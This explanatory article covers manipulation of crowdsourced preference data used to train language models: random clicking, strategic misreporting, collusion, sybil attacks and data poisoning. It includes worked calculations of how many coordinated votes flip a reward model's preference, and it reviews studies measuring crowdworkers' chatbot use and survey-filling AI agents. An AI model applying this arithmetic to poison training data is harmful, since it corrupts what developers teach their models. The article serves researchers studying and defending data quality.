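# Strategic behaviour, fraud and sybil attacks in crowdsourced preference data for AI training

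## How preference data are collected and how they can be gamed

Preference data record which of two or more outputs people judged better, or which of several proposed rules for an AI system they favoured. Developers use them to teach language models qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or the right length for an answer. The raters who supply these judgements include paid workers, ordinary chatbot users, visitors to public voting sites and members of the public who respond to consultations. Some click at random, copy their answers, vote under several names or vote for options they do not actually prefer. The effect on the finished model depends on how individual judgements are used to train it and on who is allowed to submit them.

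### From a single choice to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's request. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

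Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early research interface used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training. The label "chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the alternative shown. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong and the model can still learn from the pair.

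To turn choices into scores, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that A is chosen depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 1 in A's favour means that about 73% of choices go to A. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula does not include who made a choice or why, so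 a careful judgement and a random click have the same weight.

Developers allowed for some error early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted reward models to contractors' choices between video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds per choice. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any reply was random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption accounts for accidental errors but not for people who all err in the same direction.

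Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors, selected partly through a screening test, wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the outputs of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Forty people therefore had a large influence on the model's behaviour. If they shared the work evenly, each supplied 2.5% of it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

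Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the same pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. False judgements still affect the model, and developers have one fewer stage at which they could notice them.

This late phase of training no longer relies only on comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check, and language models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. He adds in his textbook that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

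### Who can contribute, and at what price

Developers get human judgements through four main channels: paid raters, user feedback, open voting sites and public input exercises. These channels vary greatly in how hard it is to take part.

Paid raters work under the closest supervision. A requester, the company or researcher who wants the judgements, usually buys them from a vendor that recruits and manages the raters. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries and includes detailed written instructions. The requester should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Raters must first pass any identity check and screening test the vendor or requester sets, which takes time and some skill. Once accepted, they are paid for their work, which tempts them to finish more tasks per hour.

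Chatbot companies also collect judgements from their users. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same question and asks which is better, while other products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Taking part requires only an account, often a free one, and a click. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that this method has an advantage because users know best what they wanted from their own questions. They also argue that it is hard to police because users have no incentive to answer with care. Nor can the company hide gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, among the ordinary ones, because users write the questions themselves.

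Open voting sites let visitors compare models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best known, a visitor sees two answers side by side and votes for one of them or for a tie. The votes produce a public ranking, and the same records can serve as training data. Voting takes about a minute if the visitor reads the answers and about a second if not. Voters are unpaid and can leave if they dislike the task, so they have little reason to cheat to save effort. There is more reason to cheat to influence the rankings, because rankings are worth money. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of launching a testing service for companies.

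In a public input exercise, members of the public propose rules for a model's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals, instead of judging individual answers. The organiser is typically a developer or a civic group working with one. How easily an outsider can take part depends on how the organiser recruits participants. If the organiser recruits a panel and checks who its members are, an outsider has to be selected and pass the check. If the organiser publishes a link, anyone who finds it can vote, perhaps more than once. A vote on a rule may also have more effect than a judgement of a single answer, since one adopted rule can shape a model's answers to a great many prompts.

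### Kinds of abuse

Shortcutting means judging with less effort than the task requires. A rater might click at random, always pick the longer answer, or paste the question into a language model and copy the reply.

Strategic misreporting means stating a preference one does not hold in order to move the combined result. For example, someone who mildly prefers short answers might read both answers in full and still vote for the shorter one every time, even when it is plainly worse, to pull the average towards their preference. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this formally. Each rater has a true reward function but can answer as if they had a different one, and will do so if the resulting model serves the true one better. The incentive exists because raters' answers are pooled. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement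 Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model built from many people's comparisons estimates a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training combines their choices, rather than a neutral human preference. Where groups of raters want different things, each may gain by exaggerating.

Collusion means that raters coordinate their answers, on purpose or by relying on the same source. Workers collude if they share an answer sheet, and they also collude in effect if they have never met but consult the same chatbot.

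In a sybil attack, one person or group acts through many false identities. Poisoning means adding false judgements to training data to change a model's behaviour, whether through one account or hundreds.

| Abuse | Usual motive | People and identities |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcutting | Saving effort | One person, one account |
| Strategic misreporting | Influence | One person, one account is enough |
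| Collusion | Saving effort or influence | Several people, one account each |
| Sybil attack | Extra pay or influence | One person or group, many accounts |
| Poisoning | Influence | Any number |

Real cases often fall into more than one row. Someone who runs fifty paid accounts and lets a language model fill in the answers is using a sybil attack to save effort, and has no interest in what the model being trained learns. Motive still matters when designing a defence. A rater who wants to save effort will stop once cheating becomes more trouble than the work, but one who wants influence may do 95% of the tasks honestly to stay in good standing and manipulate the rest.

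The idea of a sybil attack comes from computer networking. Peer-to-peer systems often store a file on several machines, or give several machines the same calculation, in the hope that most are sound. This redundancy fails if the machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot rule this out except under unrealistic assumptions. The system can require each identity to prove itself by using up some resource, such as computing time, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, the attacker can take them one after another and present as many identities as it likes. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers also fails once enough attackers are among the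 members.

Asking several raters the same question is a form of redundancy, so the argument applies here too. A screening test shows that whoever took it can do the work, but one person can pass it repeatedly under different names. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, which limits each account but not a person with several accounts. Accounts have to be tied to people, whether by a passport check, a phone number or a payroll record, and the attacker's budget then depends on what each additional identity costs. Douceur also warned that systems can rely implicitly on an authority that certifies identities, and that a seemingly unrelated change to that authority can leave them exposed.

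### Random clickers and a voting bloc

Suppose many raters compare answers A and B, and 70% of the honest ones prefer A. The reward difference that best fits the votes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, so honest votes alone give A a lead of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

If one rater in five clicks at random, half of those clicks still land on A, so A's share falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Its lead in reward shrinks to 0.66, about a fifth below the original lead. If the same fifth of raters choose B every time instead, A's share falls to 0.8 × 70% = 56% and its lead to 0.24, more than 70% below the original.

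Random clicking pulls A's share of the vote towards 50% but never below it, however common the clicking becomes, whereas a bloc voting for B can give B the majority. If 70% of honest raters prefer A, A loses its majority when (1 − f) × 70% drops below 50%, where f is the bloc's share of all votes. This happens when f exceeds about 28.6%. A smaller bloc is enough when honest raters are more evenly split. If only 55% of them prefer A, the bloc needs just over 9% of the votes. With 1,000 honest raters, 70% of whom prefer A, 401 extra votes for B reverse the majority. Those votes could come from 401 people with one account each, 41 people with ten accounts each, or one person with 401 accounts.

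A developer who knows the rate of random clicking can also correct for it. Cai and Li model a user's probability of picking A as ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the probability for a perfectly attentive user and η, between 0 and 1, measures attentiveness. Setting η to 0.8, its average in the example, gives the 66% again, and solving for p recovers the honest 70%. The same correction raises the bloc's 56% only to 57.5%, which is hardly better than no correction. Since η cannot go below zero, the model cannot represent a user who deliberately picks the worse answer.

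The example assumes many votes on one pair. When each pair gets only one judgement, the reward model has to estimate the vote share from similar pairs, so a bloc would need to vote consistently on a recognisable kind of answer, such as those that praise a certain product. How much a change in reward alters the AI model's behaviour depends on how strongly the reinforcement learning step then pushes that model towards high scores.

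### Honest disagreement and the missing answer key

Raters who disagree with the majority may be honest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because two reasonable people may disagree about the same pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models on people's comparisons of summaries, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even the researchers agreed among themselves on only about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, though agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

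A workforce with no cheats can still produce data that look fairly noisy. High agreement does not prove quality, since the researchers who conferred reached the sort of consensus that colluding raters would. A filter that drops raters who often differ from the majority will remove both random clickers and sincere minorities, but it will miss a bloc that votes with the majority on everything except its target. The summarisation team found that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help.

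Sometimes votes cannot show, even in principle, whether a user is paying attention. Cai and Li describe a user who picks one model's answers 60% of the time. This user may be fully attentive with a true preference rate of 60%, or may have a true rate of 100% and an attentiveness of 0.2. Both produce exactly the same data. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to establish how often the stronger one should win. This works only as far as the experts' taste matches the users', because a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look inattentive.

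In many other kinds of crowd work, requesters can detect cheating with an answer key. Anyone can confirm, for example, that a worker has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as a dog. But no answer key exists for judging which of two poems is better, or which of two kind replies is kinder. Requesters can plant comparisons with an obvious winner to catch inattentive raters, but a strategic rater pays attention and can pass. Checking judgements against the written instructions helps only where the instructions decide the case, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Outsiders can check even less, because commercial RLHF is closed. Lambert notes in the lecture that this leaves the link from instructions to data to the model's behaviour largely unaudited. Theorists have tried to do without an answer key, either by peer prediction,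 which scores raters by how informative their answers are about other raters' answers, or by strategyproof rules, under which no rater gains by misreporting.

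## Experiments on how many raters use language models

Even when a task has no answer key, a requester can study how a rater produced an answer. Text pasted from another window suggests outside help, as does prose that reads like a chatbot's. Since 2023, researchers have used both clues to estimate how many paid workers use a language model to do their tasks. Most of these experiments asked workers to write something rather than choose between two answers, so they provide limited evidence about preference data.

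### The first measurement

The first estimate came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to about 100, which they expected to take around four minutes. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

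The researchers trained their own classifier because ready-made detection software was not good enough. GPTZero, a widely used detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. Their classifier is a small language model that estimates the probability that a machine wrote a given text. They trained and tested it on the 16 original abstracts, 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training and 97% of the time on summaries of abstracts that were new to it.

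The estimate that workers used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries comes from applying two cut-off points. Of the 46 summaries, 21 had a probability of language model use above 50%, and 15 had one above 98%. The margin of error is wider than this range because there were so few summaries. The 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together stretch from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also logged keystrokes, including every copy and paste, and used the logs to check the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five as human. This is weak evidence on its own, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human texts would still rate all five as human about one time in six. Workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but this alone doesn't show that they used a chatbot, because they often pasted a passage from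 the abstract they were condensing. Stronger evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract. The classifier rated ten of these as machine-written, as one would expect if the workers had pasted them from a chatbot.

### Rates on two platforms

Later experiments used larger samples and more ordinary tasks. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave the same summarising task to 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies, and told them nothing about language models. Three methods of turning the classifier's probabilities into an overall rate of language model use gave estimates between 33% and 35%. The researchers collected the data in July 2023, according to a preprint of the study.

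The choice of task probably pushed these rates up. Summarising a medical abstract is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which is one reason the researchers chose it. Prolific says in its account of the study that the task made AI tempting to use and did not resemble a typical question on the platform. The point is sound, although Prolific has a commercial interest in making it and employed two of the study's authors.

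In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more typical task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and written questions. They recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025 and divided them into five groups. Two groups took the basic survey, one on Prolific and one on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, a third group took a ten-minute version and a fourth promised not to use AI. The fifth group, on Mechanical Turk, could not copy or paste.

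Xu and Malkin relied mainly on browser logs rather than a text classifier. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every written question, or who admitted to using a language model. This flagged 8% of the basic group on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% of the group on Mechanical Turk (41 of 49). Workers on both platforms had approval rates above 98%, so approval rates did not distinguish the two groups. The longer survey did not increase suspected use, with only one of its 50 participants flagged.

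The estimates for Prolific, about a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025, do not show that chatbot use declined, because the task and the method of detection both changed. The Mechanical Turk estimate of 83.7% is a share of accounts, and the share of people who used a model could be quite different if a few people ran many accounts. About 41% of the accounts there connected from closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did, which Xu and Malkin take as a possible sign of coordination.

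None of these experiments had an independent record of which workers had used a language model. Xu and Malkin acknowledge this and write of "suspected" use. They tried to obtain such a record by randomly assigning 88 students to use a model or not, but the students worked in person and behaved too differently from online workers for the results to apply to them. Researchers who rely on logs can wrongly suspect a worker who drafts every answer in a word processor and miss one who retypes a chatbot's reply by hand. Prolific's guidance for researchers warns that checks on typing speed wrongly flag fast typists. Veselovsky and colleagues could at least test their classifier on texts of known origin, but neither a classifier nor a log can show whether a worker asked the chatbot for a whole answer or only for better grammar.

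### Asking workers to stop, and blocking paste

The 2025 study by Veselovsky and colleagues also tested remedies. The researchers divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summarising task. The instructions either made no request, asked workers to use their own words, or told them not to use ChatGPT and warned of monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image that workers could not copy, or on a page with copying and pasting disabled. The preprint gives the classifier's estimate of language model use in each version:

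| Request | Ordinary text | Image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct ban with either obstacle cut the estimate from 27.6% to about 16%, a much larger reduction than any single measure achieved.

The ban reduced workers' admissions of ChatGPT use more than it reduced their estimated use. Among workers who saw ordinary text, the share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% without a request to avoid it to 3.0% under the ban, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Admissions were also unreliable. The researchers had near-certain evidence against 31 workers, who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted using it. A requester who bans AI and then asks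 workers whether they complied may therefore greatly overestimate the ban's effect.

Xu and Malkin's request seemed to work better. On Prolific, no participants who saw it were suspected of using a language model, compared with four in the basic group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only four suspected users in the basic group, even a fully effective request could not have produced a significant difference, so it remains unclear whether the request works on Prolific. Xu and Malkin still recommend making it, partly because it tells participants what is expected of them, and perhaps mainly because it seems to deter some AI agents that operate a web browser by themselves.

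With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to have used a language model. A further 29.4% figure covers worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. For 13.7%, the keystroke record was missing, which suggests that they had switched off the survey's monitoring script. The apparent drop from 83.7% is also hard to interpret, because pasting had been the main evidence of chatbot use. Veselovsky and colleagues make the same objection to their own obstacles. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) suggest a partial remedy, which is to keep logging attempts to paste after disabling the function.

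Obstacles to using language models probably work best on raters who are broadly willing to do the task. Others can switch to another shortcut, and the obvious one in a comparison task is to click at random.

Requesters who notice machine-written answers do not always remove them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect crowdsourced data. Of the 44 respondents who had seen such answers, 25 had excluded them and six had kept them without any special treatment.

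### Good answers that resemble one another

A requester who looked only at quality would have little reason to object to machine-written answers. In the Prolific summarising study, texts that the classifier rated as machine-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the abstract, compared with 31.2% for texts rated as human. This measure had closely tracked people's judgements of quality in earlier work, and it fell when workers were told not to use AI.

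The drawback was that the machine-written summaries were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity scale, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. Xu and Malkin found something similar when they asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and Alan Turing came up six times. Only one of the other 153 participants named someone in those fields, and most chose a relative, a friend or a performer. The suspects' longer answers were also closer to one another in meaning. Some of the contrast may come from the platforms, however, since 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 participants were on Prolific.

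For preference data, this uniformity matters more than the quality of any single answer. If raters submit a chatbot's choices, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences, which are still recorded as human. Unlike random clicks, a chatbot's biases shift the answers of every rater who consults it in the same direction.

In the earlier example, 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a lead of 0.85 in reward. Suppose a third of all raters ask the same chatbot, and it always picks B. A's share of the votes falls to 46.7% and A loses. If the chatbot always picks A, A's share rises to 80% and its lead to 1.39, so the final model leans further towards A than people wanted, and B's share shrinks from 30% to 20%. The raters who consult the chatbot have the same effect as a voting bloc, even though none of them intends to influence the model.

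Raters who use the same chatbot also agree with one another more often, which is easy to mistake for a sign of good data. Veselovsky and colleagues expect the most harm in work meant to capture the diversity of human preferences. A developer who wants a language model's judgement can get it directly, probably for less than a human rater costs. However, these studies measured only how similar the written texts were. They did not test how often raters who submit similar prose also make the same choice between two answers, and none of them trained a reward model on the results.

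### Suggestions that raters can see

Raters can pass on a model's judgement without breaking any rule, because some annotation tools display a model's suggestion and ask a person to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how such suggestions affect subjective judgements. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. They gathered about 7,000 annotations, from 350 people according to the published abstract and 410 according to a preprint version.

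In the main part of the experiment, Prolific workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five workers judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while the others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

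Workers confirmed only 40% of GPT-4's choices when unaided, but between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they saw its suggestions. Labelling the list as AI-generated therefore did little to reduce this effect. The difference was large enough to change an analyst's conclusions. Unaided workers identified four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while workers shown the plain list identified 19.

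The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the workers' labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same in both cases. A developer would face the same circularity if raters consulted the model they were evaluating.

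Workers with suggestions showed none of the usual warning signs. They did not finish faster than unaided workers, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and failed basic comprehension questions about as often. Having raters consult different chatbots would not necessarily help. Agreement was 0.62 between GPT-4 and Llama, a model from another company, compared with 0.47 between GPT-4 and unaided workers and 0.44 between Llama and unaided workers.

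The researchers put the suggestions on the screen, so the experiment does not measure how many raters would look for one unprompted. Its task is closer to preference rating than those in the summarising studies, because the workers read a passage and chose from fixed options without writing anything.

### From writing to choosing

The incentive to use a chatbot depends on how much work it saves. Writing a 100-word summary takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds. Choosing between two short answers may take less time than copying both into a chatbot, and a rater who wants to save effort can click at random, which is faster still. The high rates in the summarising studies are therefore a poor guide to quick comparisons. They are more relevant when the answers are long or technical, or when raters must explain their choice in writing. They apply most directly to other writing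 tasks, such as the sample answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote for Ouyang and colleagues.

Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, even though three current chatbots all got it right when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people paste in a chatbot's text for written questions and click carelessly through the rest. In preference data, workers like these would add random noise, which does less damage than a shared bias.

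Some people do take closed questions to a chatbot, however. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched donated ChatGPT histories to Prolific work records and found such help in only 1% of submissions, but about half of those involved choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format. (Autonomous agents that fill in whole surveys without a person are a separate matter, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they too were rare at most survey companies.)

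Chatbot use is much harder to detect when raters answer with a click, because they write no prose for a classifier to examine and paste no text for a log to record. A log can still show that a rater copied the question or left the window, but a rater who sends the chatbot a screenshot copies no text. Xu and Malkin found that counting how often raters left the window produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. Few signs of chatbot use in comparison data are therefore poor evidence that raters worked alone.

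Xu and Malkin also suggest generating chatbot answers in advance and comparing them with what participants submit. With only two options, honest raters will often match the chatbot anyway. If they agree with it 70% of the time, about 28 in every 1,000 will match it on ten comparisons in a row. A requester would need many judgements from each rater before a perfect match was strong evidence of chatbot use, and even then an honest rater who shared the chatbot's preferences would appear to be cheating.

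## What work records and surveys show about ordinary tasks

The experiments with the highest rates of chatbot use gave workers a task that a chatbot does quickly and well. To learn how often workers use chatbots in paid online work generally, researchers have looked across many tasks, using work records and surveys of workers and the people who hire them. Most of these sources suggest that chatbots contribute to a small share of the work, even though many workers have used one at some point.

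### Chat histories matched to work records

The most direct evidence comes from the ChatGPT histories and Prolific submission records of the same workers. In winter 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. That summer, Sehgal and colleagues asked them for their Prolific submission records as well, and 425 agreed. The two records overlapped in time for 408 workers. Together, these workers had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 each.

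Both files record times, so the researchers could identify the 12,564 submissions (1.76% of the total) during which the worker had messaged ChatGPT. Since people also chat about other things while they work, the researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the work the study required. Explaining the instructions or tidying up a worker's own answer did not count, but other help counted even if the study allowed it. The model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, as containing such help (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The researchers detected no rise in this rate over the three years.

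The lead author checked the model by labelling 100 of the overlapping submissions himself, and his labels matched the model's on 88. The 12 disagreements have little effect on the main finding, because even if every message sent during a study had been a request for an answer, the rate would be only 1.76%.

Workers mostly seem to have used ChatGPT for particular questions rather than whole studies. In 40% of the affected submissions, the worker had only one exchange with it. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time the worker spent on the study.

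### A few heavy users

Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but only 13.5% had help with 2% or more of their submissions. Each worker had done so much work that even rare use could explain the first figure. Someone who sought help on one submission in a thousand would have an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,750.

Most of the help went to very few people. The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64.1% of the affected submissions, and the top 10% for 78.2%. These workers also completed more studies than most, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Excluding those 21 people reduces the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%.

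By these figures, the 21 made roughly 82,000 submissions and used ChatGPT for about 5.5% of them, so a requester who inspected a single submission from one of the heaviest users would probably find nothing wrong with it. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine signals from many studies when they vet workers. They add that removing the heaviest users would eliminate most ChatGPT use only if a platform could identify them in advance.

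Concentration also makes the rate harder to predict for a developer who hires a small team. Ouyang and colleagues employed forty workers. If one worker in twenty is a heavy user, a team of that size will contain two heavy users on average, but about one such team in eight will contain none. A heavy user on a long contract might also supply thousands of judgements of the same kind.

Workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life were more likely to use it for studies. Such use was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, but was unrelated to how many studies a worker completed per day. This gives some reason to expect more ChatGPT use in long, well-paid comparison tasks than in quick ones.

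### Opinions, choices and payment

Chatbot help extended beyond written answers and factual questions. Of the submissions with chatbot help, 55.1% had help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, and 52.6% had help with a fixed-format answer. The two groups overlap, and each makes up about half a percent of all submissions.

Neither group exactly matches preference data. Fixed formats include dates and calculated results as well as choices and ratings. The researchers separately labelled questions that asked people to judge or compare items supplied by a study, which is what raters do, but their published figures combine these with questions about attitudes and personal facts. A submission counted as affected even if ChatGPT had answered only one question out of fifty, so the share of individual answers that came from ChatGPT may be lower still.

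A rate of 1% would do little harm in the earlier example, in which 70% of honest raters prefer answer A. If one rater in a hundred followed a chatbot that always picked B, A's share would fall from 70% to 69.3%, and its lead in reward would fall from 0.85 to 0.81.

Requesters approved and paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with AI help and 99.7% of those made without it. The researchers also confirmed 61 cases in which workers used AI even though the study explicitly banned it. One worker withdrew the submission, and requesters approved the other 60. The sample is too small to rule out a rejection rate of up to about 5%, but it suggests that ignoring a ban carries little financial risk. Prolific's optional tool for detecting language models screens only open-ended questions, so it would miss about half of the affected submissions. Because requesters approve nearly everything, an approval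 rate is almost useless as a sign of chatbot use, which is a problem for any scheme that weights raters by their record.

However, requesters do not always use the answers they approve. Some pay for a suspicious answer but leave it out of the dataset, because refusing payment would mean accusing the worker on uncertain evidence.

### Asking the workers

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, without selecting them for AI use. Of the 504 they asked directly, 11.3% said they had at some point used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Workers might deny this for fear of losing their accounts, so the other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answer.

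In a list experiment, some people read a few harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. Others read the same statements plus a sensitive one and also report only a count. An answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two statements are true of that person. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement. If the averages were 1.20 and 1.34, for example, the sensitive statement would be true of about 14% of people.

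This survey used two lists of three harmless statements, such as having listened to audio in the most recent study. Every worker answered both lists, one of which, chosen at random, also included the sensitive statement. Averaging the results from the two lists gave an estimate of 14.2%. The lists protect workers' privacy but make the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7% to 18.7%, while the interval for the direct question runs from 8.7% to 14.3%, even though that question went to only a quarter as many people. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, so the survey provides no clear evidence that workers lied when asked directly.

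Both estimates are far below the 68.4% in the chat histories. In a follow-up survey, 63.4% of workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these workers resembled the donors, and nobody else had ever used AI for a study, the share in the whole pool would be about 43%. Part of the gap may arise because the donors had completed a great many studies and so had more chances to use ChatGPT. Some people may have forgotten using it once, or may not count looking up one answer as help with a study. A few classifier errors could also make a worker who had never sought help appear to have done so, although they would barely change the overall rate. A list experiment does not correct for any of this, since it removes only the fear of exposure.

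Reported AI use also depends on how the question is worded. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of whether survey respondents would work alongside AI, 6% of Prolific participants said in June 2026 that they used AI to generate answers or pick options. Another 73% reported no use, and about a fifth said they used it only for small improvements to their language. In an earlier survey, described by Zulkey (2024) for Stanford's business school, a third of participants said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer survey questions, but that survey asked only about open-ended questions.

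### What requesters notice

Requesters' reports are harder to turn into a rate. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers they believed a language model had written.

This is compatible with a very low rate per answer. If 1% of submissions involve a chatbot, a researcher who collects 100 has a 63% chance of receiving at least one that does. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed such answers. They had had more opportunities to see them and were perhaps better at recognising them. People who had run into the problem may also have been more willing to complete a questionnaire about it.

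The 44 researchers relied mainly on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a style like a chatbot's, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five had used detection software, while nine had heard about chatbot use from the workers themselves. Some of the suspicions were probably wrong, and the researchers must have missed many well-disguised answers.

Only 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions, so at least eight of the 25 who excluded the answers from their data did so without rejecting the work. The near-universal approval in the Prolific records therefore probably overstates how many machine-written answers end up in finished datasets. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

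### Agents that answer alone

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself, gave coherent answers and passed his quality checks. He concluded in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that researchers could no longer assume that logically coherent answers came from people. He did not show how many agents were already completing surveys.

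In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many online survey respondents were AI agents. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. An automated check of each respondent's browser environment flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Retraction Watch, reporting on an earlier version, said the samples came from 13 companies, with rates of about 16% at Mechanical Turk and below 1% at the other 12.

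Even the flagged responses may not have come from modern agents. They showed poor comprehension and contradicted themselves, which is typical of the simple scripts long used to fill in surveys. By contrast, three chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey beat the human respondents on nearly every measure. Differences between platforms in the quality of human responses were several times larger than any effect of agents.

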